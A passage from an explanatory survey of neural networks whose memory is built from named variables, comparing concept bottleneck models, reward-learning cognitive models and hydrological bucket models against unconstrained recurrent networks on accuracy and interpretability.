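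Because the target contains another of the network's own predictions, a component's name is accurate only if these predictions converge to the correct values. Schlegel and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a unique solution when no chain of predictions loops back on itself, given some further conditions. In their counterexample, two predictions use each other as cumulants. With a discount of 0.95, values that start at 1 are multiplied by 1.95 at every update and grow without limit. The proof assumes a separate table entry for every history, but a real network can only approximate the solution.

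In their experiments, Schlegel and colleagues trained the recurrent layer only on the prediction targets, while a separate part of the network learned to turn the state into the final output. Errors on the main task therefore never changed the state, which removes one reason a named component might learn to store extra information.

### Accuracy and ease of training

Schlegel and colleagues wanted to know whether this constraint makes recurrent networks easier to train. They don't claim that it makes the networks easier to interpret, and their experiments measure prediction error and learning speed. They didn't test whether changing a component of the state has the effect its name implies, or whether the component carries information its name doesn't describe.

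They wanted to reduce the difficulty of tracing errors back in time. To learn that an observation from ten steps ago matters now, an ordinary recurrent network usually has to trace the current error back through all ten steps. The computation required grows with the number of steps, so researchers stop tracing after p steps. The network can then fail to learn about events more than p steps back.

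The time-series experiments used two artificial series of 600,000 points each. Mackey-Glass is an irregular series from an equation with a time delay, and the Multiple Superimposed Oscillator is the sum of four sine waves. The networks had to predict each series 12 steps ahead. The constrained network had 128 components, each predicting a discounted sum of future values, with discounts spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.95. A discount of γ has a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ), so the horizons ranged from roughly 1 to 20 steps. The researchers compared this network with a GRU of 32, 64 or 128 units, trying values of p from 1 to 32 and averaging over 30 runs.

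The constrained network's performance barely changed with p, and it did much better than the GRU when p was small. On the sine waves it outperformed the GRU at every p. On Mackey-Glass the GRU improved as p grew, and from p = 8 it learned faster and made smaller errors than the constrained network. Constraining the whole state to named variables therefore reduced accuracy on Mackey-Glass once the GRU had enough computation to train properly.

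A second comparison separates the effect of the constraint from that of the extra information behind it. The researchers gave another GRU the same 128 predictions as auxiliary tasks, meaning extra outputs to learn alongside the main one. Its state was still unconstrained, but the errors on those outputs helped shape it. The auxiliary tasks did not help on either series, and did more harm on Mackey-Glass. The advantage at small p therefore came from using the predictions as the state.

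In Compass World, the network had to predict which of five colours the agent would reach by going forward. The agent moved at random and often saw only white for many steps. The constrained network had 40 components, which predicted each colour over several horizons, and the free networks had 40 hidden units. The constrained network reached almost perfect accuracy with errors traced back only one step. It also learned noticeably faster than the free networks at p = 4, but the difference disappeared at larger values of p. Auxiliary tasks helped the free networks here, but much less than the constraint did.

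These results depend on the choice of predictions. Schlegel and colleagues deliberately tried some worse ones in Compass World:

| What the state predicts | Result |
|---|---|
| Each colour over several horizons, stopping at a wall | Almost perfect, even at p = 1 |
| The same, but without stopping at a wall | Clearly worse, because some values can grow to about 100 |
| Only the five answers that the task requires | Learned eventually, but only with p = 8 and a better optimiser |
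| Whether each colour will appear exactly 1, 2, … or 8 steps later | Very poor |
| 40 predictions designed by hand for this environment | Lower final error, but no clear gain in learning speed |

The five answers would form a sufficient state if the network could learn them, but they are hard to learn and are no use as a memory until it does. A list of named variables can therefore pass the sufficiency test from the theory section and still be a bad choice for training. The researchers report that the poorly chosen predictions made the network do worse than an unconstrained one.

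They also tried to automate the choice of predictions by generating them at random and regularly discarding those that contributed least to the output. This worked fairly well in Compass World, but it was slow, and the run lasted 100 million steps. When the chosen predictions are not enough, they suggest constraining only some components of the state.

### A readable model beside a free one

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) had already combined a readable state with an unconstrained one in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*. They first trained a hidden Markov model to predict the next character of a text, then trained a small LSTM. The output layer received both the LSTM's state and the probability of each hidden Markov state, so the LSTM only had to make up for what the simpler model missed.

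They tested the design on Shakespeare, the Linux source code and a collection of news text. The table gives some of the results for Shakespeare, measured as the average log-likelihood of the next character in new text. Values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, 10 states | 650 | −2.69 |
| Hidden Markov model, 20 states | 1,300 | −2.50 |
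| LSTM, 5 components | 865 | −2.41 |
| LSTM, 5 components, with 10 Markov states | 1,515 | −2.30 |
| LSTM, 5 components, with 20 Markov states | 2,165 | −2.26 |
| LSTM, 10 components | 2,130 | −2.23 |

Adding the hidden Markov model improves an LSTM of a given size. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez found the same on all three texts, with smaller gains for larger LSTMs. But the combined model has more parameters, and in the last two rows, where the totals are nearly equal, the plain LSTM does slightly better. Adding a few free components to the LSTM would therefore improve accuracy about as much as adding the readable part.

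It also explains only part of the prediction. When the researchers coloured the text by the most likely Markov state, one state matched spaces, another matched punctuation and the ends of words, and a third matched some of the vowels. They had to name the states after training, as with the numbered centroids in the section on known states. Some of the LSTM's components tracked similar features, such as the symbols that mark comments in Linux code. Nothing in the design stops the LSTM from making most of the prediction itself, which would bypass the Markov states.

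Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also fitted a 20-state hidden Markov model to the hidden vectors of an already trained LSTM. On Shakespeare it scored −2.74, worse than a 20-state model trained directly on the text, so the fitted model lost much of the information the LSTM used to predict.

A looser approach constrains the form of the state without naming its components. *Interpretable Latent Variables in Deep State Space Models* (2022) makes the forecast a weighted sum of these components and adds a statistical penalty that shrinks redundant ones. It reports better forecasts on two public benchmarks, but a person still has to work out what each component represents.

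### Concept bottleneck models

In the concept bottleneck models described in the theory section, the names come from people's labels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways of training the two parts, the first of which predicts the concepts and the second the answer:

- In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept values.
- In sequential training, the first part learns to predict the concepts, and the second part then learns from its predictions.
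- In joint training, both parts learn together, and the loss is the error on the answer plus a weight λ times the error on the concepts.

One of their tasks was to identify 200 species of bird in photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the share of birds misidentified.

| Training | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| No concept labels | 17.5 |
| Joint | 19.9 |
| Independent | 24.0 |
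| Sequential | 24.3 |

On a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays with ten concepts, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network. The performance lost by using named variables therefore varied between tasks, as it did between the two time series above.

On the bird data, the bottleneck models predicted about 97% of the concepts correctly, while a linear probe fitted to the ordinary network after training predicted about 91%. Both percentages look more impressive than they are because most birds lack most of the attributes, but the probe made roughly three times as many errors.

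A user can also correct a concept and see the answer change. In the X-ray task, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with a radiologist's values lowered the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

These models take one image at a time. For a sequence, the designer has to decide where to put the bottleneck. If a recurrent network predicts concepts from a free state at each step and bases its output on them, the concepts describe the output but not the memory. If only the concepts pass to the next step, they describe the memory too, but they must then be sufficient for every later output. For example, a network that predicts "two 0s at the end" from a free state can solve the three-zeros task with any internal code, but carrying only this concept forward is not enough, because the network also needs to track whether the sequence so far ends in one 0 or none.

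Most existing sequential versions don't use the stricter design. *Learning Optimal Summaries of Clinical Time-series with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) bases predictions about hospital patients on readable summaries of their records, such as how long a measurement stayed above a threshold. The model computes these summaries from the record instead of carrying a named state forward. *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2024) uses a soft constraint, which rewards a forecasting model for making parts of its internal representation similar to the time of day and to the output of a simple linear forecaster. Accuracy was mostly unaffected. When the times in the data were shifted, changing the time-of-day part of the representation could correct the forecasts without retraining.

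### Measuring leakage

The jointly trained bird model's error rate was about four percentage points lower than the sequential one's, although both used the same concepts and predicted them about equally well. One plausible explanation is leakage, since joint training rewards the model for putting extra information about the species into its concept values.

But separate training does not prevent leakage either. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then used its concept values to predict whether other digits were odd or even. Both concepts are false for all of these other digits, so if the values carried no extra information, accuracy would be about 50%, the same as guessing. It was well above that.

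The extra information is in the probabilities. Suppose the model gives a 3 a 10% chance of being a 5 because the lower halves look alike, and gives a 0 only a 1% chance. Both values mean "no", but a later layer can learn that values near 10% often come from a 3, which is odd. The part of the model that predicts the concepts was never trained on the odd-or-even labels, so its training did not reward leaking this information. The same leak could occur in a general value function network, even though its state is not trained on the main task.

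In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined a related failure. They used saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects a prediction, to find which part of the image each concept depended on. The pixels that mattered often did not correspond to the named feature. A model might, for example, infer a bird's wing colour from the rest of the bird, because the two go together in the training photographs. Its predictions of wing colour would then be accurate on similar photographs but unreliable on a bird with an unusual combination of features. Saliency maps are imperfect, so this is weaker evidence than the digit experiment.

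In 2025, Parisini and colleagues, whose cancer example appeared in the theory section, defined two scores that measure leakage. Roughly, the first measures how much more information the model's concept values give about the answer than the true values do. If the true concepts provide 0.60 bits of information about a yes-or-no answer and the model's values provide 0.75 bits, the other 0.15 bits must have leaked. The second score measures how much information one concept's value gives about the other concepts, beyond the real relationship between them. Both scores were good predictors of how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts.

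The measurements are not yet routine. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, also from 2025, tested a similar score on artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage. The score followed the true amount, but its stability depended on the type of classifier used to estimate the information. The number of concepts and input features also affected leakage.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is rounding, as in the rainfall example. In the digit experiment, rounding would turn both the 10% and the 1% into "no" and remove the leak, but it again lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete.

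Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to recover the lost accuracy by other means. They kept the concepts as yes-or-no values and added a side channel, a few unnamed yes-or-no components for information the named concepts leave out. They also let the prediction of each concept depend on the earlier ones, since concepts such as wing colour and back colour are related. The resulting models were about as accurate as leaky ones and responded much better to corrections. However, the side channel isn't constrained to represent named concepts, so a designer has to check how much the model relies on it.

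Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead give each concept more capacity by using two learned vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model mixes the two according to the concept's probability. During training, the method randomly replaces some predicted concepts with their true values to prepare the model for corrections. These models are accurate and respond well to corrections, but Parisini and colleagues found that they leak substantially whatever settings the designer chooses.

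*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) instead penalizes any information that a component holds beyond its own concept. This targets leakage directly, but an incomplete list of concepts still lowers accuracy.

Most of these tests use single images, and a recurrent state makes the problem harder. Correcting a concept in an image model affects one answer, but in a recurrent network the correction also passes through the update, which may depend on the information that the correction erased. In the rainfall example from the theory section, replacing 6.004 with 6 spoils only the next output, because the model then stores a new reading. A component that accumulates over time, such as soil moisture, could carry the error forward for months.

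## Models of human and animal choice with free and named memory

Psychologists use small models with named variables to explain how people and animals learn from rewards. In a typical experiment, a person or a rat chooses repeatedly between a few options and receives a reward after each choice. The classic models store one number per option, the reward the chooser currently expects from it. Researchers can also fit an unconstrained recurrent network to the same choices. Both kinds of model receive the previous choice and its reward, and both output a probability for each next choice. If the network predicts new choices better, the difference shows how much the named variables miss.

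### The expected reward of an action

The standard model is Q-learning, which writes Q(a) for the expected reward of action a. After the chooser takes action a and receives a reward r, the model updates this value:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves towards the new reward. Suppose α is ½, the value starts at 50 points, and the same action pays 80, 60 and then 20 points:

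50 + ½(80 − 50) = 65

65 + ½(60 − 65) = 62.5

62.5 + ½(20 − 62.5) = 41.25

With this learning rate, the update computes the running average from the first section. In the simplest version, the values of the other actions stay the same.

The output function turns the values into choice probabilities. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where β sets how strongly choices follow differences in value. Suppose β is 0.1 and the other three actions are worth 50 points each. After the second update above, the model gives the first action a probability of 54% and each of the others about 15%.

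### From a fully named state to a free one

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) puts neural networks inside a classic model to find out which of the model's assumptions make it less accurate. The data are 617,871 valid choices that 862 people made online. On each trial, a participant pressed one of four keys and won between 1 and 100 points. The average reward of each key drifted at random over a block of 150 trials, so participants had to keep learning. Every block had a new set of drifting rewards, which gave the flexible models more varied behaviour to learn from.

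Eckstein and colleagues fitted every model to 690 participants, used 86 others to choose settings such as the number of hidden units, and compared the models on the remaining 86. A model with many parameters therefore could not score better by overfitting the data it was fitted to.

Their score, "predictive accuracy", is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the choices people made, not the share of choices for which its best guess was right. A model that gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two actual choices scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, or 60%. A model that always gives the four keys equal probability scores 25%.

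| Model | What determines the updates | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best classic model | Fixed equations | 60.6 |
| Flexible update | Networks with the same inputs as those equations | 60.8 |
| Context | Networks that also receive the values of all four actions | 65.4 |
| Free memory | Networks with hidden states of their own | 68.3 |
| Unconstrained recurrent network | Everything left to training | 68.3 |

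The best classic model, selected from 48 variants, has six parameters. It extends the update above by making the values of actions decay towards their starting level and by giving the last action a bonus or penalty regardless of its reward, which captures a habit of repeating or switching. Its state therefore consists of expected rewards and repetition scores.

The flexible-update model keeps this state but replaces the equations with networks. One network receives the reward and the chosen action's old value, and returns the new value. It could learn any rule that depends on these two numbers, such as one in which disappointments count more than pleasant surprises. The model scored 0.2 points higher than the classic model, which was not a statistically significant difference, and the rule it learned was almost linear, like the original equation. The Q-values in this model still behave like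 running averages, so their name is still accurate. But the model scored 7.5 points lower than the unconstrained network, a gap that a better equation for the same isolated update would not close.

The context model lets the values of all four actions influence the update. A reward of 50 points could then have a different effect when the other keys seem to be worth 10 points than when they seem to be worth 90. This raises the score by 4.6 points without adding a variable to the state. But it also gives training more ways to put other information into a Q-value, since the network only has to predict choices. Nobody can measure the reward a participant expects, so the test from the theory section, which overwrites a named variable with its true value, is not possible here.

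In the free-memory model, each of the two networks has a hidden state of its own, and the reward network no longer receives the old Q-values. Choices still depend only on the expected rewards and repetition scores, but the free state now affects how the model computes them. This model predicted choices as well as the unconstrained network, even though it keeps several restrictions:

- It applies the same update to every action, and the values of unchosen actions decay at a fixed rate.
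- The network that processes rewards does not know which action produced them, and the network that processes actions does not receive rewards.
- The model adds the outputs of the two networks to get the score of each action.

Removing any of these restrictions did not improve the model's predictions. The classic separation between learning from rewards and learning from one's own actions therefore does not seem to make predictions worse on this task.

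However, the expected-reward variable no longer does much of what it was meant to do, which was to summarise past rewards. The reward network cannot recover the chosen action's old value, so the new Q-value is not a running average. It is closer to a rating of the latest reward, and the free state determines how high a given reward is rated. Most of the summary of past rewards is now in the free state. This fits the first section's definition of a bypass, although here the researchers built it deliberately and could see where it was.

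### Reading the free memory

Eckstein and colleagues interpreted the reward network's free state by finding the directions along which it varied most. They named the first direction reward sensitivity. The network converts rewards to Q-values along an S-shaped curve, and moving the state in this direction makes the curve steeper or flatter. When sensitivity is high, a small difference between two rewards produces a large difference in value. Sensitivity rises slightly after large rewards and falls slightly after small ones.

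Some tests outside the network supported the name. When the model's sensitivity was high, participants were more likely to repeat a choice that had earned a high reward and less likely to repeat one that had earned a low reward. Sensitivity also predicted their response times, although the model was trained only on choices and rewards.

Interventions showed that the memory influences the model's calculations. The researchers fed the network a long run of identical rewards, then switched to a different one. The network's Q-value for the new reward depended strongly on the earlier run, and the effect took up to several dozen trials to disappear. They also changed the state along individual directions and recorded how later Q-values shifted. These experiments test the interpretation of the network, but they cannot show that a participant's brain contains the same variable.

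The researchers describe the other directions less precisely. Some mostly reflect the last few rewards, while others reflect the whole history and may indicate how rewarding the task has been overall. They change the range, offset and steepness of the curve in various combinations. The same reward also produces a smaller Q-value early in the block than later, which could support a shift from exploring to settling on one key. The researchers explained much of what the memory does, but did not reduce it to a short list of named variables with simple updates.

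They also ran the models on the task and compared their choices with the participants'. Suppose a key pays 80 points and then 60 in one case, and 40 and then 60 in another. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of ½, the running average ends at 62.5 in the first case and 52.5 in the second. A classic model is therefore more likely to repeat the choice in the first case. People tended to repeat it more in the second, as if they expected a rising reward to keep rising. The context and free-memory models reproduced this preference, but the classic and flexible-update models did not.

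Longer patterns of choices further distinguished the models. Participants often stayed with one key for many trials, and sometimes tried each of the four keys once in four consecutive trials.

| Average | People | Flexible update | Context | Free memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a run of repeated choices | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Number of cycles through all four keys | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

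The free-memory model comes closest on both measures, but it still produces too few cycles.

Eckstein and colleagues fitted a single model to everyone, so a network with a free memory could infer what kind of player someone is from their early choices, and predict their later choices better for that reason alone. The researchers' additional analyses ruled this out as the explanation for their main results, but they acknowledge that it may contribute.

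### Networks with one to four units

Another approach leaves the state free but makes it very small. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted GRUs to individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. In one task, two monkeys made 15,500 choices between two options. One option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the probabilities swapped without warning.

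The networks fitted to animal choices usually needed only one to four units. Two units were best for the monkeys and four for mice on a more complicated task, and larger networks did no better. With the same number of state variables, the networks also predicted choices better than all of the more than 30 classic models. This is consistent with the result of the flexible-update model above, because a GRU unit can respond to every input and every other unit, whereas each Q-value in that model could respond only to its own history. The GRUs also have more freedom in their updates, since a network of one or two units has about 40 to 80 weights and a classic model has 2 to 10 parameters.

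The researchers named the variables after fitting, by plotting how the state changes. For two actions, a network's preference is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first:

L = ln(P(first action) / P(second action))

An L of 0 means indifference, and an L of 1 means a 73% chance of choosing the first action. In a one-unit network, L describes the whole state, so Ji-An and colleagues could plot the change in L against its current value, with one curve for each combination of action and reward. A curve crosses zero at a fixed point, which is the preference the chooser would settle on if the same event kept happening.

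The plots distinguish between theories. In a model that infers which option is currently better, an unrewarded choice of one action counts as evidence for the other, whereas in Q-learning an unrewarded choice moves the chooser towards indifference. The one-unit network for one monkey behaved much more like Q-learning, but its curves bent in a way the classic models did not predict. The monkey's learning rate seemed to depend on how strong its preference already was.

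The researchers drew the state of a two-unit network as a point on a plane and its changes as arrows. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the monkey's chosen action drifted towards the value of the other action. If the chosen action has a value of 0.8 and the other 0.4, ordinary forgetting pulls the 0.8 towards 0, but the network pulled it towards 0.4. When the researchers added this rule to a Q-learning model, the new model beat versions with ordinary forgetting and almost matched the two-unit network. In this case, interpreting a free state helped the researchers build a better model with named variables.

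Another unexpected rule appeared in a two-stage task, where each action usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes leads to the other. In several rats and mice, a reward after a rare transition moved the animal towards indifference instead of strengthening a preference. Animals that showed this effect more strongly tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.62.

People were harder to model. On three human tasks, including a four-option task much like Eckstein and colleagues', the best networks had 5 to 20 units. Each person contributed only 150 to 200 trials, while the tiny networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to beat the classic models. To need less data from each subject, Ji-An and colleagues trained a large "teacher" network on all subjects' data, then trained a small "student" network for each person to match the teacher's probabilities. For one mouse, this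 reduced the data needed from 3,000 trials to 350.

For the human tasks, they interpreted networks with three or four units by fitting linear equations to the changes in preference. These networks outperformed classic models with the same number of variables, but larger networks predicted best. The interpretation therefore leaves out whatever the additional units contributed.

### Making the network pay for information

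A third approach starts with more variables than necessary and penalises the network for using them. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) gave each of five state variables its own small update network. Before a variable's value passes to the next trial, the model multiplies it by a learned number and adds Gaussian noise with a learned variance. Every input to an update network passes through a similar noisy bottleneck.

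The theory section considered noise of a fixed size as a way to limit leakage. Here, training chooses the amount of noise and pays for every bottleneck that lets information through. The cost measures how far the noisy value's distribution is from pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1:

cost = ½(m²z² + s − 1 − ln s)

If m is 0 and s is 1, the penalty is zero and no information gets through. If m and z are both 1 and s is 0.01, the value passes almost intact, and the penalty is ½(1 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61) = 2.31. The training loss is the prediction error plus the sum of these penalties times a weight that the researcher sets. A variable stays in use only if it reduces the prediction error by more than its weighted penalty.

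Miller and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents whose variables they knew. One was a Q-learner that chose between left and right in 1,000 sessions of 500 trials. The network trained on these sessions used only two of its five variables. These two closely followed the Q-values for left and right, and each changed only after the matching action, as in Q-learning.

The other chooser stored a running average of all its rewards and a preference between left and right. It changed the preference according to how far the latest reward was above or below the average. The network recovered both variables and how they were updated: the average did not depend on which action the chooser took, and the preference depended on the average. The penalty did not name the network's variables, but it made them easy to match to the chooser's.

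They then fitted the networks to 20 rats choosing between two options with drifting reward probabilities. For one rat, they showed how the state changed with the price of information:

| Price | Variables in use |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | One, which mixes reward seeking with a tendency to repeat choices |
| 0.01 | Two, the second being a slower tendency to repeat |
| 0.003 | Three, including a very slow one that changes how the other two update |

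Across the rats, the networks with a penalty of 0.003 predicted choices about as well as the best handmade model, which also has three components. With a penalty of 0.001, they did slightly better than that model and about as well as LSTMs. This is promising, but the networks that matched the LSTMs used a lower penalty than any of the examples in the table. A lower penalty generally lets more variables and connections stay in use, so a network that predicts this well may not be easy to read.

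The penalty also has to suit the data. With simulated agents, high penalties removed variables that the true model contained, and low penalties left in extra ones. Choosing the simplest network that predicted well recovered the right structure. With real animals, the researchers have no known model to compare the structure against, and they describe a fitted network as a hypothesis that needs further experiments.

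### Searching for readable programs

Some researchers have recently searched for short computer programs that predict choices, instead of training a neural network to do so. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) ran this search with a language model inside an evolutionary algorithm in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*. On data from three species, the programs predicted choices better than the best existing cognitive models.

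Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* that earlier searches of this kind did not match neural networks. Their method first searches for the most accurate program, then for simpler programs whose accuracy stays above a chosen minimum. On average across five datasets, the most accurate programs scored about the same as recurrent networks. On human choices in a four-option task, they scored 5.8 points higher than the handmade model and 0.9 points lower than the recurrent networks.

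The most accurate programs were about 13 times as complex as the handmade models, by a measure based on their variables and operations. They had familiar variable names and many comments but were too long and repetitive to understand easily. The simplest programs were about 59% as complex as the handmade models, and nearly all of the discovered programs predicted better than those models. Simpler programs predicted less accurately, so writing a model as code did not remove the trade-off between accuracy and readability.

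A familiar name in a program can also be misleading. In the programs for the human task, the chosen action's value seemed to follow an error-driven update like the one in Q-learning. When Kasenberg and colleagues removed parts of the programs, they found that a simpler rule was enough: the latest reward overwrites the old value. The free-memory model of Eckstein and colleagues also ignores the old value. Two different methods therefore cast doubt on the running average as an account of these choices.

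In the same programs, the values of unchosen actions drift towards a recent average of all rewards. This rule predicts that the latest reward encourages a person to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards encourage switching because they raise only the value of the alternatives. The researchers found this pattern in the human data. The rule could also explain the preference for rising rewards. The chosen action is worth 60 points whether its rewards were 80 then 60 or 40 then 60, but the alternatives are worth more after the falling rewards.

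The name "expected reward" may also be wrong because the variable measures habit. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) analysed six published datasets and a new one, and found that a mixture of two processes fitted the choices. One resembles working memory, which learns quickly but holds little information for a short time. The other learns more slowly and strengthens the link between a situation and a response after wins and losses alike, so its variable does not measure expected reward. At first glance, classic models approximate this mixture well. A Q-value can therefore help to predict choices without matching anything a person stores.

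### Whether small size or naming does the work

Miller and colleagues also tested whether keeping a network small is enough to make its variables readable. They fitted ordinary two-unit GRUs to their simulated choosers, and these predicted nearly as well as larger networks. For the Q-learner, each unit often matched one Q-value. For the chooser with an average and a preference, the units mixed the two, and each unit's update depended on the other unit and on all the inputs. The same happened with a simulated chooser that counted clicks on its left and right, although the network had only one variable to learn.

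A small state therefore gives a researcher less to plot, but its units need not correspond to separate variables, and in the two-number network in the first section they did not. When Ji-An and colleagues interpreted their two-unit monkey network, they used a version with a diagonal readout, in which each unit feeds the score of only one action. This hard constraint helped make the network readable, along with its small size.

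Keeping a network small also seems to hurt prediction less than restricting it to named variables, as far as different experiments can be compared. On the rats' choices, Miller and colleagues found that GRUs with more than two units gained at most about half a point. On the human task, prediction fell by 7.5 points when each value could depend only on its own past and the reward. However, the rats had only two options, and people needed larger networks even in the tiny-network study. Most of the loss on the human task also came from the restricted update, since the context model recovered 4.6 of the 7.5 points with the same list of variables.

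### Larger datasets and harder tasks

Whether free or named memory does better can depend on the amount of data. In Eckstein and colleagues' data, the unconstrained network's advantage grew with the size of the training set. Kasenberg and colleagues found that a recurrent network did worse than the handmade model on their monkey data, probably because that dataset was smaller. Equal accuracy on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that naming the variables doesn't reduce accuracy.

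All of these tasks are also simple. They offer two to six actions and repeat the same kind of choice hundreds of times, so a small state may well be enough. Miller and colleagues say their method might need prohibitively large datasets for considerably more complex tasks, and Ji-An and colleagues warn that theirs may be hard to scale.

The methods can still be useful for networks that are not trained to imitate people or animals. Ji-An and colleagues trained a larger recurrent network to earn as much reward as possible in the two-stage task. Earlier researchers had interpreted the behaviour of such networks as planning with a learned model of how actions lead to stages. The plot of this network's preferences looked more like Bayesian inference about which stage currently gives the most reward. But when the network had the same preference on two trials and saw the same outcome, its preference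 could change by different amounts, because its state also contained traces of earlier inputs.

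## River-flow models with free and physical state

Hydrologists forecast a river's flow from the weather with unconstrained LSTMs, with models whose state consists of physical stores of water, and with hybrids of the two. Researchers fit all of these to the same rivers, so they can compare the models' accuracy. They can also check the models' states against independent estimates of soil moisture and snow, whereas nobody can measure the reward that a rat expects.

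A physical model divides a river's catchment, the land that drains into it, into a few connected stores, which hydrologists call buckets. Each bucket holds an amount of water S, in millimetres of depth averaged over the catchment. The simplest kind releases water in proportion to what it holds:

outflow = S / k

If a bucket holds 60 mm and k is 20 days, it releases 60/20 = 3 mm in a day. If 8 mm of rain falls and 1 mm evaporates that day, the bucket ends with 60 − 3 + 8 − 1 = 64 mm. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, point out that bucket models, like an LSTM, consist of an update function and an output function. A bucket model is in effect a small recurrent network in which every component is a named variable with a hard constraint.

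The usual score for a forecast is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency:

efficiency = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences between the observed flow and its mean)

Suppose a river carries 2, 4, 9 and 5 mm on four days, and a model forecasts 3, 4, 7 and 5 mm. The squared errors sum to 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 5. The mean flow is 5 mm, so the squared differences from it sum to 9 + 1 + 16 + 0 = 26. The efficiency is 1 − 5/26 = 0.81. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast that always gives the mean flow scores 0, and there is no lower limit.

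### Soil moisture and snow in free states

Kratzert and colleagues trained a separate LSTM with ten cells for each of two American catchments, one snowy and one without snow. Each LSTM received a year of daily weather and predicted the flow on the last day, with efficiencies of 0.76 and 0.72 on new data. The researchers had no observations of the water stores, so they compared the cells with the stores of an established bucket model. In both catchments, several cells correlated strongly with the bucket model's soil stores. In the snowy catchment, some cells also correlated with the model's snow store.

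They then examined the cell that best matched the snow store, using a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a cell's value. As expected of a snow store, precipitation raised the value and sunshine lowered it, and both had an effect only when the temperature was near or below freezing. The soil results were less clear because the match with the deep store was closer in the catchment where groundwater contributes less to the river, which the researchers could not explain.

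*Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (2020) describes a similar comparison on simulated rivers, where soil water and snowpack are known exactly. An LSTM trained only to predict the simulated flow developed components that tracked both.

A network can also spread one quantity over many cells, so Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) used linear probes on the whole cell state in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*. They trained one LSTM with 64 cells on 669 catchments in Great Britain and fitted the probes to soil moisture at four depths from ERA5-Land, a global dataset. The probes' median correlation with soil moisture across catchments ranged from 0.77 in the deepest layer to 0.90 in the layer from 7 to 28 cm. For snow depth, it was 0.84 across the 33 catchments with appreciable snow.

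To test whether the probes recovered information about the particular river and day, Lees and colleagues also trained them on mismatched data. They paired the LSTM's states with soil moisture from a different catchment, or shifted the data by 180 days. The table gives the correlations they report for these controls and for the original pairing.

| Soil depth | Correct pairing | Different catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
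|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The correct pairing does best at every depth, so the states do contain information about the particular catchment. But a probe still reaches a correlation of about 0.7 with the wrong river, which makes a correlation of 0.9 less impressive. The wrong river probably works this well because much of Britain gets wet and dries out at the same time.

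The probes also recovered changes in soil moisture better than its level. A single linear probe covered all catchments, and its estimates for unusually wet or dry ones were too close to the national average. Adding a separate constant for each catchment largely fixed this.

The soil moisture in ERA5-Land is not measured directly either, but computed from weather data by a land-surface model. When Lees and colleagues used satellite-based estimates instead, the median correlation was 0.64. The satellite estimates and ERA5-Land had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so soil-moisture data provide an independent but inexact check on the state.

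### A bucket model steered by an LSTM

*To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) compares free and physical states on the same British catchments. The physical model has five buckets, one for snow, one for soil water, and three for water taking a fast, medium or slow route to the river. Eight parameters control how water moves between them. In the stand-alone version, the researchers tuned these parameters separately for each catchment and then kept them constant.

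In the hybrid version, an LSTM takes the weather and a description of the catchment as input, and outputs new values for all eight parameters every day. The bucket model then uses these values to calculate the flow. Training adjusts the LSTM to make the calculated flow accurate, and neither part receives any data on soil moisture. The buckets have names and follow fixed equations, but the LSTM that sets the parameters has a free state with 64 cells.

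Across 669 catchments, the median efficiency was 0.87 for an LSTM alone, 0.84 for the hybrid and 0.76 for the bucket model alone. Using a physical state therefore reduces median accuracy only slightly when an LSTM controls it. The hybrid did worse than the LSTM in the most difficult catchments, with an efficiency below zero in 44, compared with 3 for the LSTM.

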